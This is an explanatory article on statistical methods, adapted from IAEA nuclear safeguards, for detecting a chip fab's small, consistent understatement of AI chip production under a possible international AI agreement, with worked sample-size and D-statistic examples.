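# Detecting small, consistent understatement in a chip fab's declared production figures

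## What a fab would declare, and what a small understatement would hide

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would place the fabs that make AI chips under inspection. Training a large AI model takes thousands of these chips, and only a few plants in the world can make them, so any limit on AI hardware would naturally start with a reliable count at the plant. The operator would declare what the fab produced, and inspectors would check the declaration.

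An operator who wants to hide chips can leave a whole production line out of the declaration, but many people would know the line exists. A less conspicuous method is to understate every figure by a percent or two. Each declared number then stays well within the range inspectors expect, and the hidden amount becomes large only as it accumulates over thousands of wafers and many months.

Nuclear inspectors have long checked declarations of this kind. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material under the nonproliferation treaties, and how international inspectors regularly verify these declarations, largely by measuring on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs the inspections, calls a slight falsification a "bias defect" and has statistical methods for finding one. No fab works under such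 a regime today, so applying these methods to chips is an extrapolation. The example fab below is invented, but its size is realistic.

### From wafer to good die

Wafers travel through a fab in lots, normally of 25. Each wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular circuits, the future chips, which are called dies. All the dies printed on a wafer are its gross dies. Dust or a badly aligned layer ruins some of them. Those that pass an electrical test are the good dies, and the yield is the share of gross dies that are good.

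Wafer starts are the number of wafers that enter processing in a given period, and wafer outs are the number that finish it. The two figures rarely match in any one month because an advanced wafer takes months to process, so many wafers are always in process, and because the fab scraps wafers that break or that a machine spoils. A full declaration would cover starts, outs and scrap, along with the number of gross and good dies per lot or per wafer.

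The illustrative fab finishes 20,000 wafers a month, which is 800 lots. Its wafers are 300 mm across and its dies are large, about 800 square millimetres each, as is typical of AI chips. Each wafer yields only 64 whole dies, although its area equals that of 88, because rectangles fit badly into a circle. On average 40 of the 64 are good, a yield of 62.5%. The standard deviation between wafers is 6 good dies, so roughly two wafers in three have between 34 and 46. In a month the fab prints 1.28 million gross dies, of which 800,000 are good.

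For comparison, *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) puts the output of a typical fab at 5,000 to 8,000 wafers a week, or about 22,000 to 35,000 a month. That paper deals with smart-card chips of around 10 square millimetres, and more than 6,100 of them come from a single wafer. A wafer of AI dies holds about a hundredth as many, so each missing die matters that much more.

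If the operator understates good dies by 1%, it hides 8,000 a month, or 96,000 a year. The declared average would be 39.6 good dies per wafer instead of the true 40. In practice, the operator would write off one good die as bad on two wafers out of every five and report the other three truthfully. Leaving 200 wafers (eight lots) a month out of the records would hide the same number of dies, but inspectors would need different methods to detect it.

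### Why an agreement would start at the fab

The most detailed draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs). To make the ban verifiable, states would have to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips into declared and monitored facilities.

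Such a rule fails if new chips can reach a buyer unrecorded. Article VI of the draft therefore has a technical body monitor production from the fabrication of logic dies and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, and it halts production at any plant where tracking is not feasible. It also allows the treaty's governing council to limit total annual production. With a cap in place, compliance depends on the output figure itself. A fab that makes 2% more than its cap and declares exactly the cap is in breach, even if no inspector finds a chip somewhere it shouldn't be. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists inspections to verify that fabs produce no more than a maximum number of chips.

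The main reason to count chips at the fab is that there are few fabs to inspect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and that a lost or stolen chip is hard to tell from other computer hardware at a distance. Their inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production or distribution. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. They also assume that the cheating party is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. Such a state could easily afford to falsify its figures by 1% over a long period.

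The proposals offer very little guidance on how accurate the count has to be. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want inspections to determine the quantity and nature of the chips produced. To help with the count, they suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area, or its number of lithography machines (the machines that print the circuit patterns), to set an upper limit on what it could make. This would expose declarations above that limit, but it would not catch a fab that runs at 97% of capacity and declares 96%.

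The 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that determining the world's total production of cutting-edge AI chips "may be relatively straightforward" if someone monitors the production lines. An appendix derives how many chips an inspector must sample to catch an illegal training run with a chosen probability, but the passage on fabs has no similar derivation.

Research in 2026 has turned to other questions. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals, of which three included fab inspections and six included some form of production tracking. They expect that tracking every new chip from fabrication to installation would be technically sufficient today, partly because governments could, in the worst case, halt production at the few plants concerned. Their main concern is whether such measures will still work as the number of chips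 needed for a violation falls. They conclude that production tracking will in principle, but they assume that the count at the fab is correct.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) comes closer to the subject. It cites the IAEA's material accountancy, the bookkeeping of nuclear material through a facility, as a reference point, and rates physical inspections, including those of fabs, as currently deployable but limited by labour. Two other works would have inspectors look at fabs for different reasons. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes monitoring chip production to see whether chips are getting more powerful, and Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, focus on hardware integrity. The neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing they call for would also be useful for counting production,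 because fabs guard their yield figures closely.

Checks further down the supply chain cannot fully make up for a loose count at the fab. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out how inspectors at a data centre would confirm that the number of chips and their serial numbers match what the owner reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Such visits have weaknesses. In a smuggling case that led to the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. But even a flawless visit only compares chips with a list. If a fab never declares a die and the die ends up in an undeclared building, it will be on no list and inspectors will find no serial number missing.

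### An honest fab or a falsifying one

Suppose inspectors pick 100 wafers at random from a month's output of the example fab, test every die themselves, and find an average of 40.3 good dies per wafer. The fab has declared an average of 39.6. The difference of 0.7 could be due to understatement or luck. The number of good dies per wafer has a standard deviation of 6, so the average of a 100-wafer sample has a standard deviation of 6 divided by the square root of 100, which is 0.6. An honest fab would show an excess of 0.7 or more in about one month out of eight.

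Hypothesis testing is the standard way to decide such cases by a rule that all sides know beforehand. It compares two hypotheses. The first is that the fab is honest and its true average equals the declared 39.6. The second is that the fab is understating its average by a specified amount, here 1%, and the true average is 40. The inspectors fix a threshold and raise an alarm if their sample average exceeds it.

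The test can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag an honest fab, with probability alpha (the false alarm probability), or miss a falsification of the stated size, with probability beta. The detection probability is the chance that it flags such a falsification, which is 1 minus beta.

With 100 wafers and a threshold of 40.6, the false alarm probability is about 5% and the detection probability is only 16%. Lowering the threshold to 40.0 raises the detection probability to 50%, but inspectors would then accuse an honest fab in one month out of four. No threshold gives both few false alarms and reliable detection, because with samples of 100 wafers, the results from honest and falsifying fabs largely overlap. Inspectors need more or better measurements to tell them apart.

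A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a fab is honest. At a detection probability of 16%, a fab that falsifies its figures passes about five tests in six. Alarms also need careful interpretation, because a monthly test with a false alarm probability of 5% has a 46% chance of flagging an honest fab at least once in a year. An inspectorate would have to treat a first alarm as a reason to measure again, and would have to tell governments this in advance.

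So far the trouble has come from real differences between wafers. Inspectors can remove most of it by comparing each wafer they test with the figure the fab declared for that wafer. Measurement error remains, and it comes in two forms.

Random error varies from one measurement to the next. For example, a test needle makes poor contact with one die, or a borderline die passes in the morning and fails in the afternoon. These errors go in both directions and average out, but slowly, because halving their effect takes four times as many measurements.

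Systematic error affects a whole series of measurements in the same way. If the inspectors' test equipment is slightly stricter than the fab's and rejects an extra 0.4 of a die per wafer on average, they will find 39.6 good dies where there are 40, which matches the falsifying operator's declaration. Testing all 20,000 wafers would only make the inspectors more confident in the wrong figure. If the equipment is slightly too lenient, they will find more good dies than an honest fab declared, and the fab will look guilty.

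### How much hidden production would matter

No sample can rule out an understatement of one die, so an inspection needs a goal quantity, written M, which is the total hidden amount it should be able to detect. Nuclear safeguards can base this quantity on weapons physics. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, the approximate amount from which someone could make a first bomb. Chips have no agreed equivalent, but the draft treaty offers some reference points.

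The table below takes its first two columns from Scher and colleagues, who calculated how long a given number of H100s would need to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half the theoretical speed. The other two columns are illustrative and compare these numbers with the example fab's output, on the rough assumption that each good die becomes one chip as fast as an H100.

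| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Share of one month's good dies | Share of one year's good dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 0.002% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.0125% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | 0.125% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | 12.5% | 1% |

If the goal quantity were the treaty's own limit of 16 chips, no statistical test could realistically detect the loss, because 16 chips are only one in 50,000 of the good dies produced in a single month. Only a chain of custody that follows each die individually might detect it. A 1% understatement kept up for a year would yield 96,000 chips, enough to complete a training run at the banned level in about three hours and one a hundred times larger in 12 days.

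A sensible goal probably lies between these, depending on what other methods can find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that the prospects at 1,000 are unclear. If smaller batches of chips are likely to stay hidden, production accounting has to catch them before they leave the fab, so M should be no more than about 10,000 dies. The example fab could put that many aside in five to six weeks by understating output by 1%, or in a year at 0.1%. A goal quantity therefore needs a time period, because the same M is a much smaller percentage of output over a longer period. M might need to be lower still because, according to Scher and Thiergart, advances in distributed training could let several sites of, for example, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together.

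Inspectors could arguably tolerate more error in the count of dies, but only if they keep tight accounts of memory and packaging. A die cannot be used for training without high-bandwidth memory, which according to Koopmanschap and Barten only three firms produce, and advanced packaging, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates. An operator who hides 96,000 dies must also obtain memory and packaging for them without leaving a record. Even if the accounts are tight, the operator could store the dies and wait.

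The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks a minimal deal needs much less precision than this. He expects that intelligence agencies could probably estimate the other side's chip stock to within 5% without much difficulty, and he considers that sufficient. Part of his reasoning is that nobody is likely to start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records will exist, and that governments wanting a deal will try to prove their own numbers.

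One reply is that public estimates are much less accurate than this. The research firm SemiAnalysis and the news agency Bloomberg gave figures for Huawei's chip production in 2025 that differ by 50%, and intelligence agencies may not do much better in the next few years. The United States and China would also each have reason to distrust documents from the other's manufacturers. But these are limits on what outsiders can know without access to the fabs, so if anything they are a reason to let inspectors in.

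The second part of the reply is that the accuracy a deal requires depends on the share of chips to be destroyed. If both sides agree to destroy 90% of their chips but the count has missed 5% of one side's stock, that side keeps 15% of what it had instead of 10%, which is 50% more than intended. If they agree to destroy only half, the same miss leaves that side with 55% instead of 50%, which the other side might well accept.

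Percentages can mislead. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that enough untracked chips may undermine a regime even when the great majority remain easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. An uncertainty of 5% on that figure is about a million chips, more than ten times what the example fab would hide in a year by understating its output by 1%.

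## Gross, partial and bias defects, and the limits of pass-fail checks

Inspectors who compare each wafer with its declared figure need to decide how large a discrepancy to look for. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the amount an operator declares and the amount inspectors measure, and distinguishes three sizes. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from an item; in a partial defect, some fraction of it remains; and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

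An operator who hides chips has more good dies on a wafer than the records state, whereas one who diverts plutonium leaves less in a container than recorded. The chip operator keeps the surplus after cutting up the wafer, so inspectors would have to test the wafer before it is cut. If a wafer has 40 good dies, declaring it a total loss would be a gross defect, declaring 28 a partial defect and declaring 39 a bias defect.

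The glossary gives no percentages for these terms, and in practice the boundaries depend on the instruments. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) give figures for used reactor fuel, which operators store under water in assemblies of roughly 100 to 250 thin pins. Inspectors check whether anyone has removed pins. The quickest instrument, a viewer for the faint light the fuel gives off in water, takes an experienced inspector three seconds per assembly but detects removal only if every pin is gone. A digital version takes a minute and works once 30% of the pins are missing. A gamma-ray scanner takes seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into it, and detects the loss of a single pin.

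### Yes-or-no tests and measurements

An attributes test is a check with a yes-or-no answer, such as looking at a seal for signs of tampering. In a technical manual on inspection statistics, the IAEA (1982) mentions an even simpler one, tipping a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what the records state. The measurement error of this test is hard to quantify, but an inspector would presumably notice a container that was less than half full. In a fab, inspectors might power up a few dies on a wafer the operator has written off to see whether they work.

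A variables test measures a quantity and checks whether it differs from the declared value by more than measurement error can explain. Weighing the container is a variables test, and so is testing all 64 dies on a wafer and counting the good ones.

Inspectors can also measure an item much more finely than by tipping a container, but use the result only to decide whether that item crosses a threshold. The IAEA calls this a "variables test in attribute mode". Suppose the threshold is four dies above the declared figure. A wafer with three undeclared good dies then passes, just as a correctly declared wafer would, and the inspectors make no further use of the three-die difference.

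With any such check, inspectors succeed only if they pick a falsified item and the test then identifies it as falsified, so the detection probability depends on both chances. Planners often simplify the second by assuming that a test always detects a discrepancy above its threshold and never detects one below it. For discrepancies above the threshold, the detection probability is then the chance that inspectors pick a falsified item, which is simple to calculate.

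### How many items to check

Suppose there are N items and the operator has falsified d of them, each by more than the threshold. The inspectors test n items chosen at random and treat a single defect as detection. They miss the falsification only if their sample contains none of the d falsified items.

The first falsified item escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the sample of n comes from the other N − 1 items, so the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. The chance that all of them escape is the product of d such factors:

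(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − d + 1))

The first factor is the largest, so the product is at most (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this expression equal to beta, the acceptable chance of a miss, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N × (1 − beta^(1/d)), rounded up

The number of falsified items, d, is the goal quantity M divided by the amount hidden in each one, again rounded up. For a detection probability of 95%, n is roughly 3N/d unless d is very small, so doubling the number of falsified items roughly halves the number of checks needed.

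The 1982 manual applies the formula to a uranium fuel plant with 12,000 items of 20 kg each and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. An operator who empties items completely must empty 75 to reach the goal quantity. Inspectors must check 470 items to have a 95% probability of finding at least one of them, but a crude test is enough because the defects are gross.

The operator could instead take less from each item, little enough to pass the crude test. The manual suggests setting that test's limit at about four times its standard deviation. A test with a standard deviation of 5% would then miss anything under 20%, which is 4 kg per item. Inspectors need a more precise instrument to find these medium defects, but they only have to check 96 items with it. The number falls because the operator now has to falsify 375 items to collect the same 1,500 kg, so each random draw is five times as likely to hit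 one. Each of the 96 checks takes more work, since it may involve weighing, sampling and chemical analysis.

The manual also covers an operator who spreads the falsification over several groups of items, which in a fab could be different chip designs. Inspectors calculate the sample for each group as if all of M were missing from it. If only a third of M is missing from a group, the chance of failing to detect it there is beta^(1/3), which is much higher than beta. But the operator must hide the rest in other groups, and when the chances for all groups are multiplied together, the exponents add up to one, so the overall chance of escaping detection is about beta. In the manual's example with seven groups, three ways of splitting the 1,500 kg give an overall chance between 4.3% and 4.9%, against a planned 5%. This method need not require more checks. If the example fab made two designs on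 10,000 wafers each, inspectors would check 149 wafers of each, or 298 in all, the same number as for a single design.

### Hiding 8,000 dies in different ways

The figure of 298 comes from the example fab's hidden 1%, or 8,000 dies a month. To hide them as whole wafers, an operator needs to declare 200 good wafers as total losses. With N = 20,000, d = 200 and beta = 0.05, the formula gives 298 checks. It gives 229 for a detection probability of 90%, the highest level the IAEA commonly uses, and 70 for 50%.

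Inspectors could probably manage with far fewer checks. The formula applies when nothing in the records indicates which items are false. Here, a wafer recorded as having no good dies stands out, because two wafers in three have between 34 and 46 good dies. Inspectors would put the declared losses in a separate group. If there were 400 of them and half were really good, six checks would be enough. The fab would have to keep its rejected wafers until the inspectors had seen them.

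Smaller falsifications are harder to detect in the records, but they involve more wafers. The table shows illustrative results for the same 8,000 dies, again for 95% detection. The last column uses the manual's rule of thumb to give the largest standard deviation, in dies per wafer, at which a test could still identify the defect.

| Good dies hidden per falsified wafer | Falsified wafers | Wafers to check | Largest standard deviation of the test |
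|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 298 | 10 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 8 | 0.25 |

Spread over all 20,000 wafers, the hidden dies average 0.4 per wafer, or one die on two wafers in five, as in the last row. Inspectors whose test has a threshold of eight dies will find no defect on any of these wafers, even if they check all 20,000.

Krieger and colleagues give a similar example for a pond of 2,000 fuel assemblies, each containing 4 kg of plutonium. Suppose inspectors put 20 assemblies through the scanner and check the rest with the viewer, the quickest instrument. Although they have checked every assembly, their chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, the IAEA's goal quantity for plutonium, is only about 3%. The viewer would not detect the removal of 95 of the 96 pins from each of three assemblies, and the scanner covers only one assembly in a hundred.

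### How accurate the formula is

The formula slightly overstates the required sample size because it replaces the exact product with a simpler, larger expression. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that an exact calculation needs the same number of items or up to three fewer in all cases relevant to safeguards. They consider the saving worthwhile where each measurement is expensive.

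Approximations can also produce samples that are too small. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger gives the example of 78 items with a 3% defect rate, or 2.34 defective items. Software will accept this impossible number in the exact formula and return a sample of 56. Allowing for either two or three defective items, in proportions that average 2.34, gives 58. His tables also show that population size hardly matters once the population is large. At a 3% defect rate and 95% confidence, a sample of 99 is enough for 15,000 items and also for 10 million. Likewise, if the fab's operator wrote off 200 good wafers every month, inspectors who only needed to find one in a year would need about 300 checks for the whole year, not for each month.

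A larger error comes from assuming that all items hold the same amount. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) notes that this assumption generally fails to some extent and shows how to adjust the sample. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) models an operator who collects the goal quantity from as few items as possible by emptying the fullest ones.

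In the example fab, this operator would write off the best wafers. If the number of good dies per wafer follows a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, the top 142 wafers have about 56 or 57 each and together supply the 8,000 dies. Inspectors would then need 418 checks instead of 298 to keep a 95% chance of detection. With 298 checks, the chance would fall to 88%. This loss is moderate, and inspectors could avoid most of it by planning from the start for the operator to write off the best wafers.

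The formula also assumes that every falsified item is falsified by the same amount. In one example from Krieger and colleagues, a diverter takes 4 pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others. A plan designed for a detection probability of 50% then achieves 85% or 91%, depending on which instrument the inspectors use first. Krieger and colleagues leave open whether unequal falsification always helps the inspectors. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) also tested the assumption, and its results suggest that the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements is complicated.

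Another simplification is to treat a test as certain to detect defects above its threshold and unable to detect smaller ones. Picard and Stirpe (1985), in *Improved Sample Size Determination for Attributes and Variables Sampling*, simulated inspections without such approximations and found that the cautious formulas lead to larger samples than necessary. They also found that the best plan depends heavily on the instruments' measurement uncertainty. For the fab, this uncertainty matters far more than small changes in the number of wafers sampled.

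### Counting without error

The falsification that looks hardest to find is one undeclared die on each of 8,000 wafers. If inspectors and the fab could both count good dies perfectly, any difference between the inspectors' count and the declared figure for a wafer, even of a single die, would prove the declaration false, and an honest fab would never cause an alarm.

Since 40% of the wafers are false, a randomly chosen wafer matches its declaration with probability 0.6. Six wafers all match with probability 0.6^6, or 4.7%. Six exact counts therefore detect the falsification with a probability of just over 95%, and they involve testing only 384 dies. (The formula's answer of eight is an example of its slight excess. A closer approximation in the 1982 manual, which replaces N with N − (d − 1)/2, gives six.)

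In the earlier example, inspectors with 100 wafers had only a 16% chance of detection because they compared averages instead of checking each wafer against its own record.

Spent fuel inspection is a published parallel, because the gamma-ray scanner in effect counts pins. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond of 2,500 assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium, and require a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. If the diverter takes one pin from each of 384 assemblies, the formula requires only 15 scans. But their full plan includes 379 scans, 543 checks with the digital viewer and 172 with the simple one. An experienced inspector would need about 53 hours for the measurements alone, which they call unrealistic. Nearly all the scans are needed to catch a diverter who takes 28 pins, just under the digital viewer's limit, from each of only 14 assemblies. With an instrument that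 counts exactly, small falsifications spread over many items are the easiest to find, so an operator who expected exact counts would do better to falsify a few wafers heavily.

Krieger and colleagues exclude the possibility that someone replaces the missing pins with dummies that give a similar signal. A fab operator might similarly try to make good dies fail the inspectors' test and restore them later. Even a perfect count of the dies that pass would then match a false declaration.

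### What measurement error does to the threshold

Pass-fail checks for small defects become unreliable when the counts are noisy. Suppose for simplicity that the inspectors' count for an honest wafer differs from the fab's by a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one die. Inspectors will then count at least one die more than the fab declared on about one honest wafer in six. A difference of one die therefore doesn't prove understatement, and the inspectors have to raise the threshold.

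If inspectors test six wafers and want at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest fab, the threshold must be about 2.4 dies above the declared figure. A wafer with one undeclared die exceeds that threshold only 8% of the time. The whole inspection's chance of detection drops from 95% to 21%.

Testing more wafers helps only a little. Each additional wafer is another opportunity for a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise with the sample size. With 100 wafers, the threshold is about 3.3 dies and the detection probability is 38%. With 1,000 wafers, which means testing 64,000 dies, the threshold is about 3.9 dies and the detection probability is only 56%. If the standard deviation were a quarter of a die, however, the six wafers would again be almost as good as an exact count.

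Almost every wafer passes, but the differences in the inspectors' 1,000 noisy counts average 0.4 of a die too high. That average is much better evidence than the separate pass-fail results, which don't use it. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the IAEA's sampling plans assume this kind of item-by-item threshold test, although a test that combines the differences from all sampled items is better at detecting bias defects.

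## Testing the average difference: the D statistic and the number of measurements

The IAEA's D statistic is the average difference between declared and measured values in a random sample, scaled up to the whole population.

In the example fab, suppose the inspectors test n of the month's N wafers. For each one they subtract the number of good dies the fab declared from the number they count themselves. Then

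D = N × (sum of the n differences) / n

A positive D points to understatement, because the inspectors found more good dies than the fab declared. The IAEA subtracts in the opposite order, because its inspectors look for missing material.

If the average difference is 0.4 dies and N is 20,000, D is 8,000 dies, the number the operator in the example hides each month. Inspectors can therefore use D to estimate the hidden total as well as to justify an alarm.

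The IAEA's 1982 manual works through a case in which the discrepancy has the same direction. A shipper declares 2,116.42 pounds of uranium-235 in 22 cylinders. The receiver measures all of them, so the result needs no scaling up. The receiver finds more than the shipper declared in 17 cylinders and less in five, and the total is 3.48 pounds above the declaration. The standard deviation of this total is 3.82 pounds, so measurement error easily explains the discrepancy, even though most of the cylinders differ in the same direction.

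### Why the average is more accurate than a single count

Suppose for now that the fab is honest and that there is no systematic error, which averaging would not reduce. Each difference then consists only of random error, with standard deviation sigma. Sigma includes the errors of both sides, because the fab's test can misjudge a die as easily as the inspectors' can.

Each difference has a variance of sigma². When errors are independent, their variances add, so the sum of n differences has a variance of n × sigma² and a standard deviation of √n × sigma. The average is the sum divided by n, so its standard deviation is sigma/√n. The standard deviation of D is N times that.

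For the fab, we assume sigma is 2% of the average wafer's 40 good dies, or 0.8 of a die. This is slightly more precise than the one-die error assumed earlier for the pass-fail checks. On a single wafer, an understatement of 0.4 of a die is half the typical error. Over 100 wafers, the hidden dies add up to 40, while the errors, which partly cancel, add up to only about 8.

### How many measurements the test needs

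Let delta be the understatement per wafer that the inspectors want to detect, here 0.4 of a die. Let alpha be the probability of a false alarm and beta the probability of a miss. A normally distributed quantity has probability alpha of being more than z_alpha standard deviations above its mean, and z_beta is defined the same way for beta. For a false alarm probability of 5% and a 95% chance of detecting the falsification, z_alpha and z_beta are both 1.645.

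If the fab is honest, the average difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of sigma/√n. The inspectors get the false alarm probability they want by setting the threshold at

z_alpha × sigma/√n

If the fab is falsifying, the average difference varies around delta instead. To keep the probability of a miss down to beta, the threshold must lie at least z_beta standard deviations below delta:

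z_alpha × sigma/√n ≤ delta − z_beta × sigma/√n

Moving both terms with sigma to the same side and solving for n gives the required number of measurements:

n = ((z_alpha + z_beta) × sigma / delta)², rounded up

With the fab's numbers, this is (3.29 × 0.8 / 0.4)², or 43.3, so the inspectors need to test 44 wafers, which hold 2,816 of the 1.28 million dies printed in the month. They raise an alarm if the average difference exceeds 0.2 of a die, or a D of about 4,000. If D turns out to be 8,000, the 95% confidence interval for the number of hidden dies runs from about 3,300 to 12,700. This is enough to show that something is wrong, but not whether the operator has hidden more than a goal quantity of 10,000.

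Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, use practically the same constant. To have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium with a 5% false alarm rate, they require the standard deviation of D to be at most 8 kg divided by 3.3. In their example, with 200 items and a random error of 5% in the inspectors' instrument, this takes 22 measurements.

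The number of wafers needed is proportional to the square of sigma/delta, so detecting an understatement half as large takes four times as many. Detecting 0.5% in the fab takes 174 wafers, and a sample of 44 would detect it only about half the time. For the full 1%, 35 wafers give a 90% chance of detection, and 11 give a 50% chance.

Reducing false alarms requires measuring more wafers. Burr, Krieger and colleagues describe a test that raises an alarm when D exceeds three of its standard deviations, or a similar multiple. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the chance of a false alarm over a year of monthly tests falls from 46% to 1.6%. Inspectors in the example would then need to measure 87 wafers a month instead of 44 to keep the detection probability at 95%.

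### A declared figure for every wafer, or only an average

These sample sizes assume paired data, in which the inspectors compare their count for each wafer with the fab's declared figure for that wafer. If a wafer has 50 good dies instead of 40, both sides should find 50, and the difference is still only measurement error.

If the fab declares only a total or an average for the month, the data are unpaired. The inspectors can compare the average of their sample with the declared average, but the result depends on which wafers they picked. The IAEA calls this statistical sampling error. According to its manual, inspectors can usually ignore this error because nuclear facilities measure every item and inspectors compare the values item by item, but it could be a major source of error where a facility has no measured values for individual items.

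In the example fab, differences in the number of good dies per wafer would be by far the largest source of variation. That number has a standard deviation of 6, which is 15% of the average, and measurement error adds almost nothing to that. The table gives illustrative sample sizes for a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% detection rate.

| Understatement | Good dies hidden per month | Wafers to test, unpaired (sigma 15%) | Wafers to test, paired (sigma 2%) |
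|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40,000 | 98 | 2 |
| 2% | 16,000 | 609 | 11 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 2,436 | 44 |

The unpaired numbers are slightly too high when the sample is a substantial part of the population, because the inspectors then know more about the remaining wafers. The finite-population correction reduces 2,436 measurements to about 2,170. Testing all 20,000 wafers would eliminate sampling error, but measurement error with a sigma of 0.8 would still give D a standard deviation of about 113 dies, which is small.

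Inspectors need roughly 55 times as many wafers to detect the same 1% understatement if the fab doesn't declare a figure for each wafer. With those declarations, the 100 wafers in the earlier example would give a detection probability of over 99% instead of 16%, at the same 5% false alarm rate.

A fab might resist declaring the yield of every wafer. A declaration for each lot of 25 wafers would reveal less and could work nearly as well. Inspectors would test every wafer in the lots they chose and compare the total for each lot with the declared figure. Two lots, or 50 wafers, would be enough to detect a 1% understatement if the operator falsified all lots to the same degree. If the operator falsified only some lots, the inspectors might easily pick two with accurate declarations.

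Pairing also requires the fab to commit to its figures before it learns which wafers the inspectors will test. Otherwise it can report those wafers truthfully and falsify the rest, and D will be close to zero.

### The same 44 wafers, tested one by one

Inspectors could instead test each of the 44 paired differences separately, raising an alarm if any wafer's count exceeds its declared figure by more than three standard deviations, or 2.4 dies. If every wafer is understated by 0.4 of a die, a given wafer has only a 0.6% chance of triggering the alarm. The probability of detection over all 44 wafers is about 24%, compared with about 95% for D.

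The two tests have similar false alarm probabilities, about 6% for the item-by-item test and 5% for D, so D's advantage does not come from allowing more false alarms. If the inspectors lowered the item threshold to two standard deviations, they would detect the understatement 95% of the time but also accuse an honest fab in 64% of inspections. *Compliance Quantified*, a textbook on data verification, points out that attributes sampling avoids this problem because it looks for differences so obvious that the false alarm probability is zero. An understatement of 1% is too small for such a check to detect.

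The contrast is weaker in practice because the operator can only hide whole dies, in this case one die on two of every five wafers. A missing whole die is easier to notice on a single wafer, so the item-by-item test now succeeds about 53% of the time. D's success rate falls slightly, to about 92%, because the share of falsified wafers in the sample varies by chance.

Franklin (1984), in *The Sampling Distribution of the D Statistic*, split the variance of D into two parts, one from sampling items whose discrepancies vary and one from the inspectors' measurement error. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds that falsified data increase the standard deviation of D and can, under certain conditions, make its distribution markedly non-normal.

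If the operator falsifies every item by the same amount, no other statistic gives a higher probability of detection than D, according to theoretical work cited in the IAEA's 1982 manual. Nobody had then found an exact solution for unequal falsification, but the IAEA recommended D for that case too and expected little loss in the probability of detection. IAEA inspectors don't rely on D alone, because an operator could concentrate the falsification in a few items that a small sample would probably miss.

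*The effectiveness of sampling plans* (2023), by IAEA researchers and a co-author, therefore studies plans that apply both D and the item-by-item tests to the same measurements. It examines whether, with D contributing to detection, smaller samples than the IAEA now plans could achieve the required probability.

If a fab understates by the same small amount everywhere, adding the item-by-item test requires testing a few more wafers. The two tests have to share the permitted false alarms. If each may use 2.5%, the combined probability of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, but the stricter threshold reduces D's chance of detecting the 1% understatement from 95% to 91%. Testing 52 wafers instead of 44 restores it to 95%. In return, the inspectors have a good chance of identifying any heavily falsified wafer in the sample. D alone could miss such a wafer, because a large discrepancy on one wafer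 might raise D too little to cause an alarm.

### Forty measurements in a uranium plant

The IAEA manual also shows how few measurements D can need in a real type of facility. Its example is the uranium fuel plant from the discussion of pass-fail checks, which takes in 240,000 kg of uranium over the period. The goal quantity is 1,500 kg, or about 0.6% of that feed. Inspectors have to verify seven groups of items, about 67,700 items in all.

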